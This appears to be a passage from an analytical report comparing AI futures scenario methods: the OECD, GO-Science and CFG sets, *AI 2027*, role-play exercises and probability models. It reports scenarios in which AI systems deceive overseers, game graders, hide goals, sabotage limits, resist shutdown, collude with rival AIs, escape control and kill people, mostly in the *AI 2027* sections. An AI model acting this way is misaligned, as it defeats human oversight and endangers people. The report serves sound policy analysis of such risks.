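These futures are recognisable and quite different, but the algorithm grouped pairs that had similar scores, and similar scores don't show that two things would happen together. Most of the ingredients of Emergence have high impact ratings: 0.88 for a fast takeoff, 0.86 for an arms race and 0.84 for AI that seeks influence. They may belong to the same scenario mainly because respondents found them all alarming. Respondents also rated the impact of advanced AI first appearing in the Asia-Pacific region at 0.66, compared with 0.20 for the United States or Europe, which probably helps explain why the most dangerous scenario takes place in Asia.

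Kilian and colleagues looked for connections between the ratings and found one cluster of slower, more distributed outcomes and another of fast, centralised ones. These clusters seem sensible, but ratings can correlate because of the people giving them. If pessimists rate both an arms race and a fast takeoff highly, the two ratings will correlate even if neither event makes the other more likely.

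### A check that may have removed nothing

The study's counts are also inconsistent. Kilian and colleagues state that the 14 dimensions have 47 values in total, but their table of ratings lists 46, and the numbers they multiply to get 15,116,544 combinations also add up to 46. With 46 values, the formula for pairs gives 981, yet they report using 1,120 pairs even after removing redundant and inconsistent ones.

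The discrepancy may come from the three superintelligence scenarios that the appendix also lists. Counting these as a fifteenth dimension would give 1,119 pairs, one fewer than the reported number. But if they were counted this way, the consistency check can't have removed any pair of values from different dimensions, since at least as many pairs remained as there were at the start.

Some pairs of values clearly should have been excluded. One combines the lowest value for capability, where AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, with a fast takeoff, where AI reaches superintelligence within days. These contradict each other, yet averaging gives the pair a likelihood of 0.36. Excluding it would have removed one combination in 16, or 944,784 of the 15 million.

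Kilian and colleagues' scheme could describe fifteen million futures, but they never examined most of them, even indirectly, so the number makes the study look more thorough than it was. GO-Science started with only 32 combinations but did more to find out which ones made sense. Kilian and colleagues' work is probably most useful as a checklist of possibilities, with definitions that another team could test properly for consistency.

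### Who chooses the axes and the stories

Even careful checking can only remove futures that the axes can describe. A team choosing two of GO-Science's original five axes for a Shell-style matrix would have ten possible pairs. A matrix of capability and cooperation would draw attention to treaties, while one of access and use would draw attention to markets. Two teams could therefore follow the method perfectly and still give a minister different impressions of what AI policy is about.

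Both sets of UK scenarios also give the whole world a single score for safety or security, which hides the variation between systems that tests of present models have found. A score of 3 could describe a world in which every AI system is moderately safe, or one in which nine companies' systems are very safe and a tenth company's is dangerous. Better engineering everywhere might help in the first world, but in the second someone needs to identify the tenth company. A future set could add an axis for how much the leading systems differ. Kilian and colleagues come closer to capturing this variation, since one of their values describes a world in which every advanced system needs its own safety technique. Respondents gave that value a likelihood of 0.53.

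Experts' biases can skew the final choice of scenarios. Kilian and colleagues note that people tend to prefer familiar options and to judge recent events as more likely. An expert who has read ten articles about AI arms races can easily imagine an arms race, while a future that nobody has written about will seem more far-fetched. Voting for "interesting" scenarios doesn't solve this, because people often find familiar futures interesting.

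People may also ignore a future because they don't like it, even after writing it down as a scenario. Art Kleiner, who wrote the profile of Wack for strategy+business, once helped an internet company imagine four futures during the dot-com boom. Three described great success. In the fourth, which the group called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet start-ups. Kleiner couldn't get the group to take Gruel seriously, and the company didn't survive.

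Teams can make the selection less dependent on taste by measuring how different their scenarios are. In GO-Science's 2023 table, the gaps between the scores for Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI "Wild West" add up to 5 points out of a possible 20, as do those between AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. With two such similar pairs, the set of five covers a narrower range of outcomes than it seems to. Replacing one scenario from each pair would have made room for the missing combinations of access and safety.

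Ritchey advises analysts to stay open to combinations that at first seem implausible or weird. Analysts could do this by drawing two or three of the surviving combinations at random and asking someone to write them up before the vote. If the writer can explain how each one came about, the experts would judge the unfamiliar futures as stories instead of as rows of scores.

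## What current scenario sets to 2030 contain

Several organisations have published scenarios for how AI might develop by about 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a February 2026 OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, has four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. GO-Science published five in June 2026: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, also has five, including Plateau, Big AI and Diplomacy.

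| | OECD | GO-Science | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The pace of progress, scored across nine abilities | Capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation | The pace of progress and how centralised development is, with nine yes-or-no conditions behind them |
| Number of futures | Four, each with two variants | Five | Five, each with two endings |
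| Probability | None assigned | Outside the report's scope | Plausible paths, not predictions |
| Lowest capability | About the level of 2025 | Substantially above the level of 2026 | Useful but narrow tools |
| Highest capability | Human level at cognitive work, or superintelligence in one variant | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An "intelligence explosion" |

None of the three sets is a forecast. The OECD comes closest to forecasting when it summarizes what its experts expected for 2030. Those expectations fitted the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but all the experts also thought a wide range of other outcomes was plausible.

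The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopted the OECD's range, but this only weakly supports the range. The OECD describes its paper as a contribution to that report. It interviewed nine specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, the report's first author, and also consulted the report's writing team. GO-Science thanks Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among the outside experts who provided reviews or advice. Where these documents agree, they do so partly because some of the same people worked on them.

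### Nine scores for each future

The OECD rates AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human level. It rated the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on all nine, and it gives each scenario hypothetical scores for 2030. The table shows the four main scenarios and two of the eight variants, both versions of Progress Continues.

| Ability | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI | Accelerates |
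|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Checking its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

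Each main scenario has a precedent from another technology. The precedent for Progress Stalls is airliners, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the antibiotics that were easy to find with existing methods. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

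The main scenarios assume that AI's abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to each other, and the variants drop that assumption. In one variant, Forgetful AI, developers greatly improve AI's creativity and its ability to monitor its own reasoning, but don't find a good way for it to keep learning after release. It can carry out long tasks unless they require it to learn something lasting that wasn't in its training data. Its scores for social interaction and problem solving also drop, because getting on with people depends on remembering them and solving hard problems often depends on remembering what came before.

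In Digital-Only AI, memory improves as it does in the main scenario, but physical skills fall further behind. Robots are no better at handling objects than they were in 2024, and AI makes less progress at interpreting complicated real scenes.

Each variant's scores add up to 30, so an average would make the two look equally capable in 2030. But a law firm that wanted an assistant to learn its clients' affairs over several years would be much better off with Digital-Only AI, and a hotel that wanted robots to clean its rooms would prefer Forgetful AI.

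The scores are coarse, since an ability can improve a good deal without reaching the next whole number. Progress Stalls also uses scores from late 2024, although it describes AI that stays at about its 2025 level.

### The same AI in two different economies

GO-Science varies society more across its scenarios than the OECD does. The British economy fares very differently in its third and fourth scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, although both score 3 out of 5 for AI capability and GO-Science describes the AI in almost the same words. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer.

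| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 3: several US companies build the leading systems | 1: two US companies do |
| Security | 5: defences stop most large-scale threats | 4: systems mostly act as intended, but serious misuse persists |
| Adoption | 4: growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s | 5: weak consumer demand cancels almost all the expected growth |
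| Labour displacement | 2: unemployment stays stable | 4: unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Global cooperation | 5: allies share safety standards | 1: many countries depend on foreign AI |

In Augmented Growth, the law, public expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff drastically, and the labour market has time to adapt. In Transformation Economy, an AI costs much less than a worker. Most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones.

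This pair shows why a forecast of AI's capability isn't enough to forecast unemployment. But because five scores change at once, the pair can't show which change makes the difference. Britain might do better in Augmented Growth because more companies compete, because countries cooperate, or mainly because there isn't enough computing power to replace everyone. A third scenario that copied Transformation Economy but had several leading companies would help to separate these explanations.

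GO-Science also chose the level of labour displacement for each scenario rather than deriving it from the AI's abilities, so the contrast is only as convincing as the two stories. GO-Science warns that the happier scenario may not last, because the customs and laws that keep people involved could weaken during the 2030s.

### One start with two endings

CFG splits each scenario in two partway through to produce a wider range of outcomes. In Plateau, AI companies run short of good data, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. In 2027 an invented company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times as much computing as any public model has used. In the ending called "A bright winter", it brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and ordinary tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. Within four months another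 invented company releases the weights of a comparable model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

The two endings show how much could depend on a single training run. But the bad ending begins with a breakthrough, so it is hardly a plateau, and neither ending shows how a lasting plateau might go badly.

In Big AI, a few American companies dominate the market while the United States restricts powerful open models. The scenario ends well for Europe if a European company builds a competitive system, and badly if Europe still depends on American firms when they start suspending their services. In Diplomacy, safety scares lead governments to cooperate, and by 2032 the world has either a licensing system for AI or a pause that is collapsing because of mutual distrust.

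CFG based these stories on the 512 combinations of nine yes-or-no conditions, after removing those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. At least one removal looks like a mistake. Unless there is a treaty, CFG rules out a world in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both conditions would hold if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else. That may be unlikely, but it isn't a contradiction, and European officials would presumably want to consider it in advance.

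### Goals and behaviour

All three sets contain much more detail about what AI can do and how people use it than about what the AI tends to pursue. None of the OECD's nine scores measures whether AI does what its developers intended. The closest measure is ethics, one of six parts of the robotic intelligence score. Two systems could both score 5 on everything except ethics, even if one followed instructions and the other deceived its users.

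GO-Science covers misalignment mainly under security, where a single score reflects whether AI acts as intended, whether people can control and understand it, and how badly criminals misuse it. A low score could mean that criminals are misusing an obedient AI or that a careful company can't get its AI to obey. These problems need different remedies, because keeping criminals away from a model doesn't change the goals it learned in training. CFG sensibly has separate conditions for whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse and whether anyone knows a reliable way to give AI its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work. But each condition has only one answer for the whole world, a limitation it shares with GO-Science's security score.

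The sets also tie misalignment closely to extreme capability. In GO-Science's set, only Take-Off has a capability score of 5, and its leading system has hidden goals, sabotages attempts to limit it and controls critical infrastructure. The set therefore leaves out futures in which AI far better than human experts does what its owners want, including those that would be very bad for everyone else.

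Where AI has not automated AI research, CFG treats the lack of a reliable alignment method as less critical, because AI would be less capable and less able to act alone. A weaker system can do less damage, but the agents in AISI's July incident were present-day models, though without some of their usual filters. A future in which moderately capable AI often breaks rules therefore seems worth describing in some detail. Open Frontier comes closest because it includes occasional rogue systems, but it is mainly about what happens when powerful models are free to download.

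### How the scenarios have held up

The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, and we now have a year of later evidence to compare it with. Time horizons are the easiest to compare because the OECD projected them for each scenario. It started from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption | 50% time horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
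| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

The OECD counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so each of its "days" is 24 hours of work rather than an eight-hour workday. Twenty-four of these days equal 576 hours, which would take someone working 40 hours a week more than 14 weeks.

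By February 2026, the longest horizon had reached 12 hours, according to METR figures cited by GO-Science. That is well over twice the highest level that Progress Stalls allows for 2030. In one place, the OECD paper gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of "2 hours 17 minutes", but even doubling that gives only about 7 hours.

The 12-hour figure also came earlier than the other three projections imply. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

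T = 7 × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1) months

where r is 1.3 for Progress Slows and 0.9 for Progress Accelerates. For Progress Continues, T is simply 7n. Going from 137 minutes to 12 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which would need 20 months if progress slowed, 17 if it continued and 16 if it accelerated. It took about six months from GPT-5's release. Starting from 217 minutes reduces the projected times to about 12 or 13 months, which is still twice as long as it took.

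Two readings are too few to show that Progress Accelerates is coming true, particularly since METR revises its tests from time to time. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, so the horizon on real research work seems to be much shorter than 12 hours. Progress Accelerates also requires AI to learn continuously, deal with people as well as a person can and come close to human level with robots, and results on software tasks are weak evidence of any of these abilities. If software keeps advancing quickly while robots lag, the result could look more like Digital-Only AI than like any of the four main scenarios.

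The projection behind Progress Accelerates depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The OECD admits that the 10% is relatively arbitrary. It calculates that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%. Starting from a seven-month doubling, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in 70 months (7/0.1), which would make the time horizon infinite in 2031. The OECD avoids this by not projecting time horizons beyond a month.

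The evidence against Progress Stalls as written is much stronger. Even on OpenAI's harder measure, the agents' success rate doubled between March and October. In the scenario, AI in 2030 closely resembles the best systems of 2025. That is already wrong for software, although the scenario also covers robots and social skills, where AI may well have improved little.

CFG's Plateau scenario has also matched events poorly, for similar reasons. It has funding for huge data centres getting harder to find by the end of 2025, and AI's capabilities levelling off further by late 2026. According to GO-Science, outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025. CFG counts AI research as automated when AI makes the whole process at least three times as fast. METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is far from a plateau, though it falls short of that threshold and measures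 something slightly different.

Big AI's account of Chinese companies is also less plausible than it was. In the scenario, they lose momentum in late 2025 because they lack chips, and are more than a year behind by early 2027. But GO-Science reports that Chinese open-weight models have stayed close behind the leaders since January 2025, and that an open-weight model now typically matches a closed one after about three months. The gap could still widen by early 2027.

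Progress could also still stop. The OECD allows for AI that advances quickly until 2027 and then plateaus, far above the level in Progress Stalls. GO-Science, writing after the 12-hour measurement, includes no plateau. Even in its Slow Burn scenario, progress slows only after 2028. Neither set includes a scenario in which AI stops improving at its late-2026 level, so officials who want to examine that outcome will have to write their own.

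## Single detailed stories and role-play exercises

A writer can follow one possible future month by month. This requires specifying who takes over whose computers and when, whereas a scenario in a set might include only the general point that ownership of AI becomes concentrated. The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that offer to do tasks such as ordering a burrito, and in one of its two endings AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Role-play exercises are just as detailed, but the participants' choices determine the plot.

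### Writing *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a situation, and on comments from more than 100 people.

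For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. They were much less sure of what follows in 2027, when AI in the story begins to speed up AI research dramatically. They thought AI might take anywhere from a fifth to five times as long as in the story to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything.

The year in the title was the authors' most likely year for AGI, not the year by which they gave it an even chance of arriving. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later years. That makes 2027 the most likely year, even though they think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving later. Lifland gave even odds that an AI able to outdo the best human coders would arrive by 2030.

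In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of them in February 2027, and from then on OpenBrain's leaders worry that slowing down would let China win.

| Model | Date in the story | Speed of progress in algorithms | What it is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | Often flatters researchers |
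| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly does what its developers intend |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 times by June | Tries to look good, and is honest only where training could check |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | Schemes against OpenBrain to gain influence and avoid shutdown |

AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because writing code faster doesn't help much when there aren't enough chips to run the experiments.

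### What the story assumes about goals

OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. Further training on long, difficult tasks then erodes these traits. Agent-3 may begin by gathering information and resources because they help it serve users. It takes effort to check whether they do, so training gradually removes the check, and Agent-3 ends up pursuing both for their own sake. OpenBrain also rewards answers that look honest, which teaches Agent-3 to be honest only on questions where researchers can tell whether an answer is honest.

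Agent-4 goes through more of this training and ends up with goals that conflict with its developers'. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time in its work, but the collective of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself, much as a company would.

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have, and say they chose one hypothesis because a concrete story needs one. Their choice is plausible but far from certain, since nobody knows how easily training produces lasting goals of this kind.

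The plot also depends on a guess that AI agents will stop reasoning in English text that people can read. By spring 2027, OpenBrain's agents reason instead in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry over 1,000 times as much information per step. As far as the authors knew when they wrote the story, no leading company had built this into its strongest models. They say that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic.

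### Two endings from one vote

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the press a memo warning that Agent-4 may be misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The evidence is inconclusive, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by being extremely useful, then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030, the AI that results from the bargain wants the land people are living on, and kills them with biological weapons.

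In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies about the same research and get contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans. By January 2028 the researchers have used it to develop an aligned successor.

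Only two members need to change their votes to change the ending, but much else has to go right after the vote to slow down. Agent-4 has to be bad at keeping its lies consistent, and the researchers have to find a training method that works within about three months. The president also has to shut down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. A real committee could vote to slow down and still lose control of its AI. AI 2027 doesn't recommend either ending as a plan, though it favors slowing down.

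### How well the predictions have held up

Kokotajlo had tried this method before. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to produce the promised sequel. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. He also predicted that models would write out their reasoning step by step, and that developers would get better answers by using more computing power for each answer. This is impressive, particularly since the predictions are so varied. But the list of successes comes from Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who say the story also got many things wrong. People are also more likely to remember a 2021 story if its predictions came true.

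*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the sequel's predictions for 2025 more systematically. It expressed each numerical result as a pace. In simplified form, if a score was predicted to rise from 40 to 60 over the year and reached 53, it covered 13 of the 20 points, a pace of 65%. The overall pace was also roughly 65%.

That figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the 15 numerical predictions. Seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating. They argue that computing power matters less than what developers can do with it, which is reasonable. Averaging the 15 individually would have given them a better grade, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

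Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but progress was slower. They also overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers when they published. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) suggests that this overestimate made the grade unfairly harsh. Suppose the forecasters thought AI saved programmers 10% of their time at the start of the year and would save 20% by the end, while the true figures were 0% and 10%. AI improved by the predicted 10 points, but it finished where they thought it had started, so it appears to have made no progress.

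Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, though they admit that some were easy because they were already true at publication. The story was clearly wrong about the race between companies. In it, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users wrote. They left it unclear whether this counted against them, but a critic could easily have marked it as a failure, which shows the weakness of self-assessment.

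The authors later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August 2026 to between 70% and 90%. At 65%, the three years from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027 would take about 4.6 years, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. It would arrive in spring 2029 at 70% and in spring 2028 at 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing and research staff to slow, so they moved their date from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

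Outside measurements give mixed results. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. In *AI 2027*, about half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing. On that split, if faster algorithmic progress explained the whole speed-up at Anthropic, algorithms would have to be improving about 2.8 times as fast as before, since (2.8 + 1)/2 = 1.9. The story doesn't reach a multiplier of 3 until January 2027, so by this measure real progress is roughly on the story's schedule, though METR's estimate is very uncertain.

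The evidence on time horizons fits the story less well. In the story, AI can complete software tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. In February 2026 the longest horizon was 12 hours, at 50% reliability. To reach even one working year of 2,000 hours by March 2027, the horizon would have to double more than seven times in 13 months, or once every seven or eight weeks. The authors say they are very unsure how long a horizon an AI would need to replace the best coders, so missing this target wouldn't necessarily rule out the rest of the plot.

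None of these grades covers the part of the story that people worry about most. The 2025 predictions mainly extended trends, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether a system like Agent-4 would scheme or how a committee would vote. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a wider check that analyses a survey of many forecasters, but the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, so it isn't fully independent either.

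### Whether detail clarifies or misleads

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a future in detail produces specific hypotheses, which can be useful even when a particular one is unlikely. Critics can also say exactly where a detailed story goes wrong. *AI 2027* invited people to write their own branches, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned for the best.

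The invitation produced some useful disagreement. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps much of the original story but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. It also questions whether OpenBrain could shut Agent-4 down as easily as it does in the slowdown ending. Adding the competitors looks well founded, given how close the real race turned out to be. Specific objections like these are much more useful as feedback on *AI 2027* than the general complaint that it is "too pessimistic."

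Critics reply that a story can be convincing at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole, because events could go differently at each step. Details such as a leaked memo or a committee meeting may make the story more believable to readers, even though adding them can only make it less probable. Arguing about the steps in one story may also distract people from futures that nobody has written about.

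*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) lists several reasons why fiction is a poor guide to AI. Writers need to entertain, they tend to give AI a body, some people's perspectives rarely reach a wide audience, and nobody holds writers accountable for bad predictions. *AI 2027* avoids some of these problems. Its main AIs are fleets of software agents, and the team has published a grade for its own predictions. The need to entertain may still apply, because a professional writer joined the project to make the text engaging.

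Readers often take *AI 2027* for a forecast. The Star headlined a 2025 article *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, though the article calls *AI 2027* a "detailed fictional scenario". The authors contributed to the confusion by writing that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and calling the story their best guess, while also describing it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note to explain what the year in the title meant.

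The difference matters because powerful people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). An official who thinks the scenario gives the expected date may prepare for the wrong year, while one who learns that it was "only a story" may wrongly ignore it. The Axios article also describes the group's July 2026 follow-up, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

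### Slower futures

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a very different account. Like the economic skeptics, they expect AI to change the world profoundly but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed. For example, a hospital can't hand over its diagnoses the day a model passes a medical exam, because it needs evidence that the system is safe with real patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and to do more and more of their work by directing and checking AI. They want governments to make society better at coping with accidents and misuse, and they are wary of drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never arrive.

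The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is stronger for the wider economy, where laws and habits slow change, than for AI companies, which can adopt their own tools immediately. Much of *AI 2027* takes place inside one such company, so evidence of slow adoption in hospitals doesn't refute it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, a slow process leads to a very bad outcome. According to the summary in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), people lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI outperforms them in more and more areas. AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions. AI-generated material changes culture, and governments come to rely on AI administration that is effective but leaves little room for democratic participation. A government that got most of its money by taxing AI companies and needed few human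 workers or soldiers would have less reason to care what its citizens want, even if no AI ever disobeyed an order. People could therefore lose power without anyone seizing it, and they may have no way to get it back by the time they notice.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it collapses. He objects that both describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that might slow or reverse the process. In both accounts, people slide towards disaster without seriously resisting. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening, disagree about it and organise. Some would form attachments to AI while others rebelled against it, and countries would adopt it at different speeds. He therefore expects the future to branch far more than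 these accounts suggest.

Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect, not only to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any superintelligence exists.

His criticism gives good reason to doubt that decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Fear of AI might lead voters to demand strict limits, or lead a government to race ahead of its rivals. Both happen in *AI 2027*, where the public turns against OpenBrain and the White House speeds up anyway. Reactions like these also make any published warning harder to grade, because the prediction in *AI 2027* will turn out wrong if Vance or anyone else acts on it and prevents the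 events it describes.

### Acting out the future

In role-play, the players decide what happens next, so they can supply some of the reactions that a single writer leaves out. Avin surveyed methods for exploring AI's future and found none that could reliably predict it. He thought participatory exercises such as role-play were perhaps the most promising, as long as they were realistic, drew on several fields and used data. His survey led directly to a game called Intelligence Rising.

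In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. Each turn, they choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and they can negotiate with each other. A technology tree shows which inventions a team needs before it can develop others. Facilitators decide what each team's actions lead to and describe how the world has changed before the next turn. For instance, a company that spends everything on capability might get ahead and then face a safety crisis. A government that wants to regulate that company has to consider what rival governments will do.

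Its designers reviewed 43 games played over four years. They report that races between teams were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did the difficulty of keeping them in force. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, presumably because a lead is of little use if a rival can steal it.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises each concentrate on a single crisis. Participants play senior American officials responding to an emergency involving very capable AI. In a large cyberattack, for example, the right response may depend on whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or the AI itself is responsible. Threatening a foreign government makes no sense if the attacker is an AI that has escaped from an American company, but officials may have to act before they know who is responsible.

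Games like these are good at exposing gaps in a plan. If three teams of experienced officials all want to call their Chinese counterparts and find that nobody knows the number, the government can fix that without knowing how likely the crisis is. The games also let people explore how one decision affects the next. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change it. Players can at least try the action and see how others respond.

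How often an outcome occurs in these games is not its probability in the real world. If a treaty survives in 12 of 40 games, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 16% to 44%, even if the games were independent random samples. They aren't random samples of the real future, because every game uses the same technology tree and many share the same referees. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble, and volunteers at a workshop may behave quite differently from a president or the head of an AI company.

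More games won't solve this problem, because some of the results come from the rules. If a referee decides that a treaty survives an accusation of cheating only on a dice roll of 5 or 6, about a third of treaties will survive an accusation, whether people play 40 games or 40,000. Designers can learn more by changing the rule and running the game again. If teams still abandon the treaty when it has good odds of surviving, the players' own reasons for leaving are worth investigating.

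## Models that put probabilities on paths

Probability models are meant to estimate how likely a future is, which role-play games can't do. The modeller breaks an outcome into events that people can estimate separately, and the result depends heavily on how the modeller connects those events.

### Chains and alternatives

A chain produces its outcome only if every step happens, so the outcome can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If six independent steps each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all six happen is 0.8^6, or about 0.26.

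When several routes lead to the same outcome, only one has to succeed for the outcome to occur. If five independent routes each have a 0.1 probability of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.41.

Both results change if the events are connected. Two steps at 0.8 have a 0.64 chance of both happening if they are independent, but a 0.8 chance if they always occur together. The general rule is

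P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B once A has happened. Connections have the opposite effect on alternatives. If a single event would open all five routes at once, and nothing else would open any of them, the chance of a success falls from 0.41 to 0.1. A modeller who overlooks such connections will therefore make chains look too unlikely and alternatives look too likely.

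The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires all of several conditions and disjunctive if any one of them is enough, and notes that real disasters can mix the two. For example, a disaster might happen if two conditions both hold or if a third does. If the conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability of disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) × (1 − 0.1), or 0.28.

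### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers analyse the safety of nuclear power plants with fault trees. They put a disaster at the top, write its possible causes underneath, and then do the same for each cause. An AND gate means everything below it has to happen for the event above it to occur, and an OR gate means any one thing is enough.

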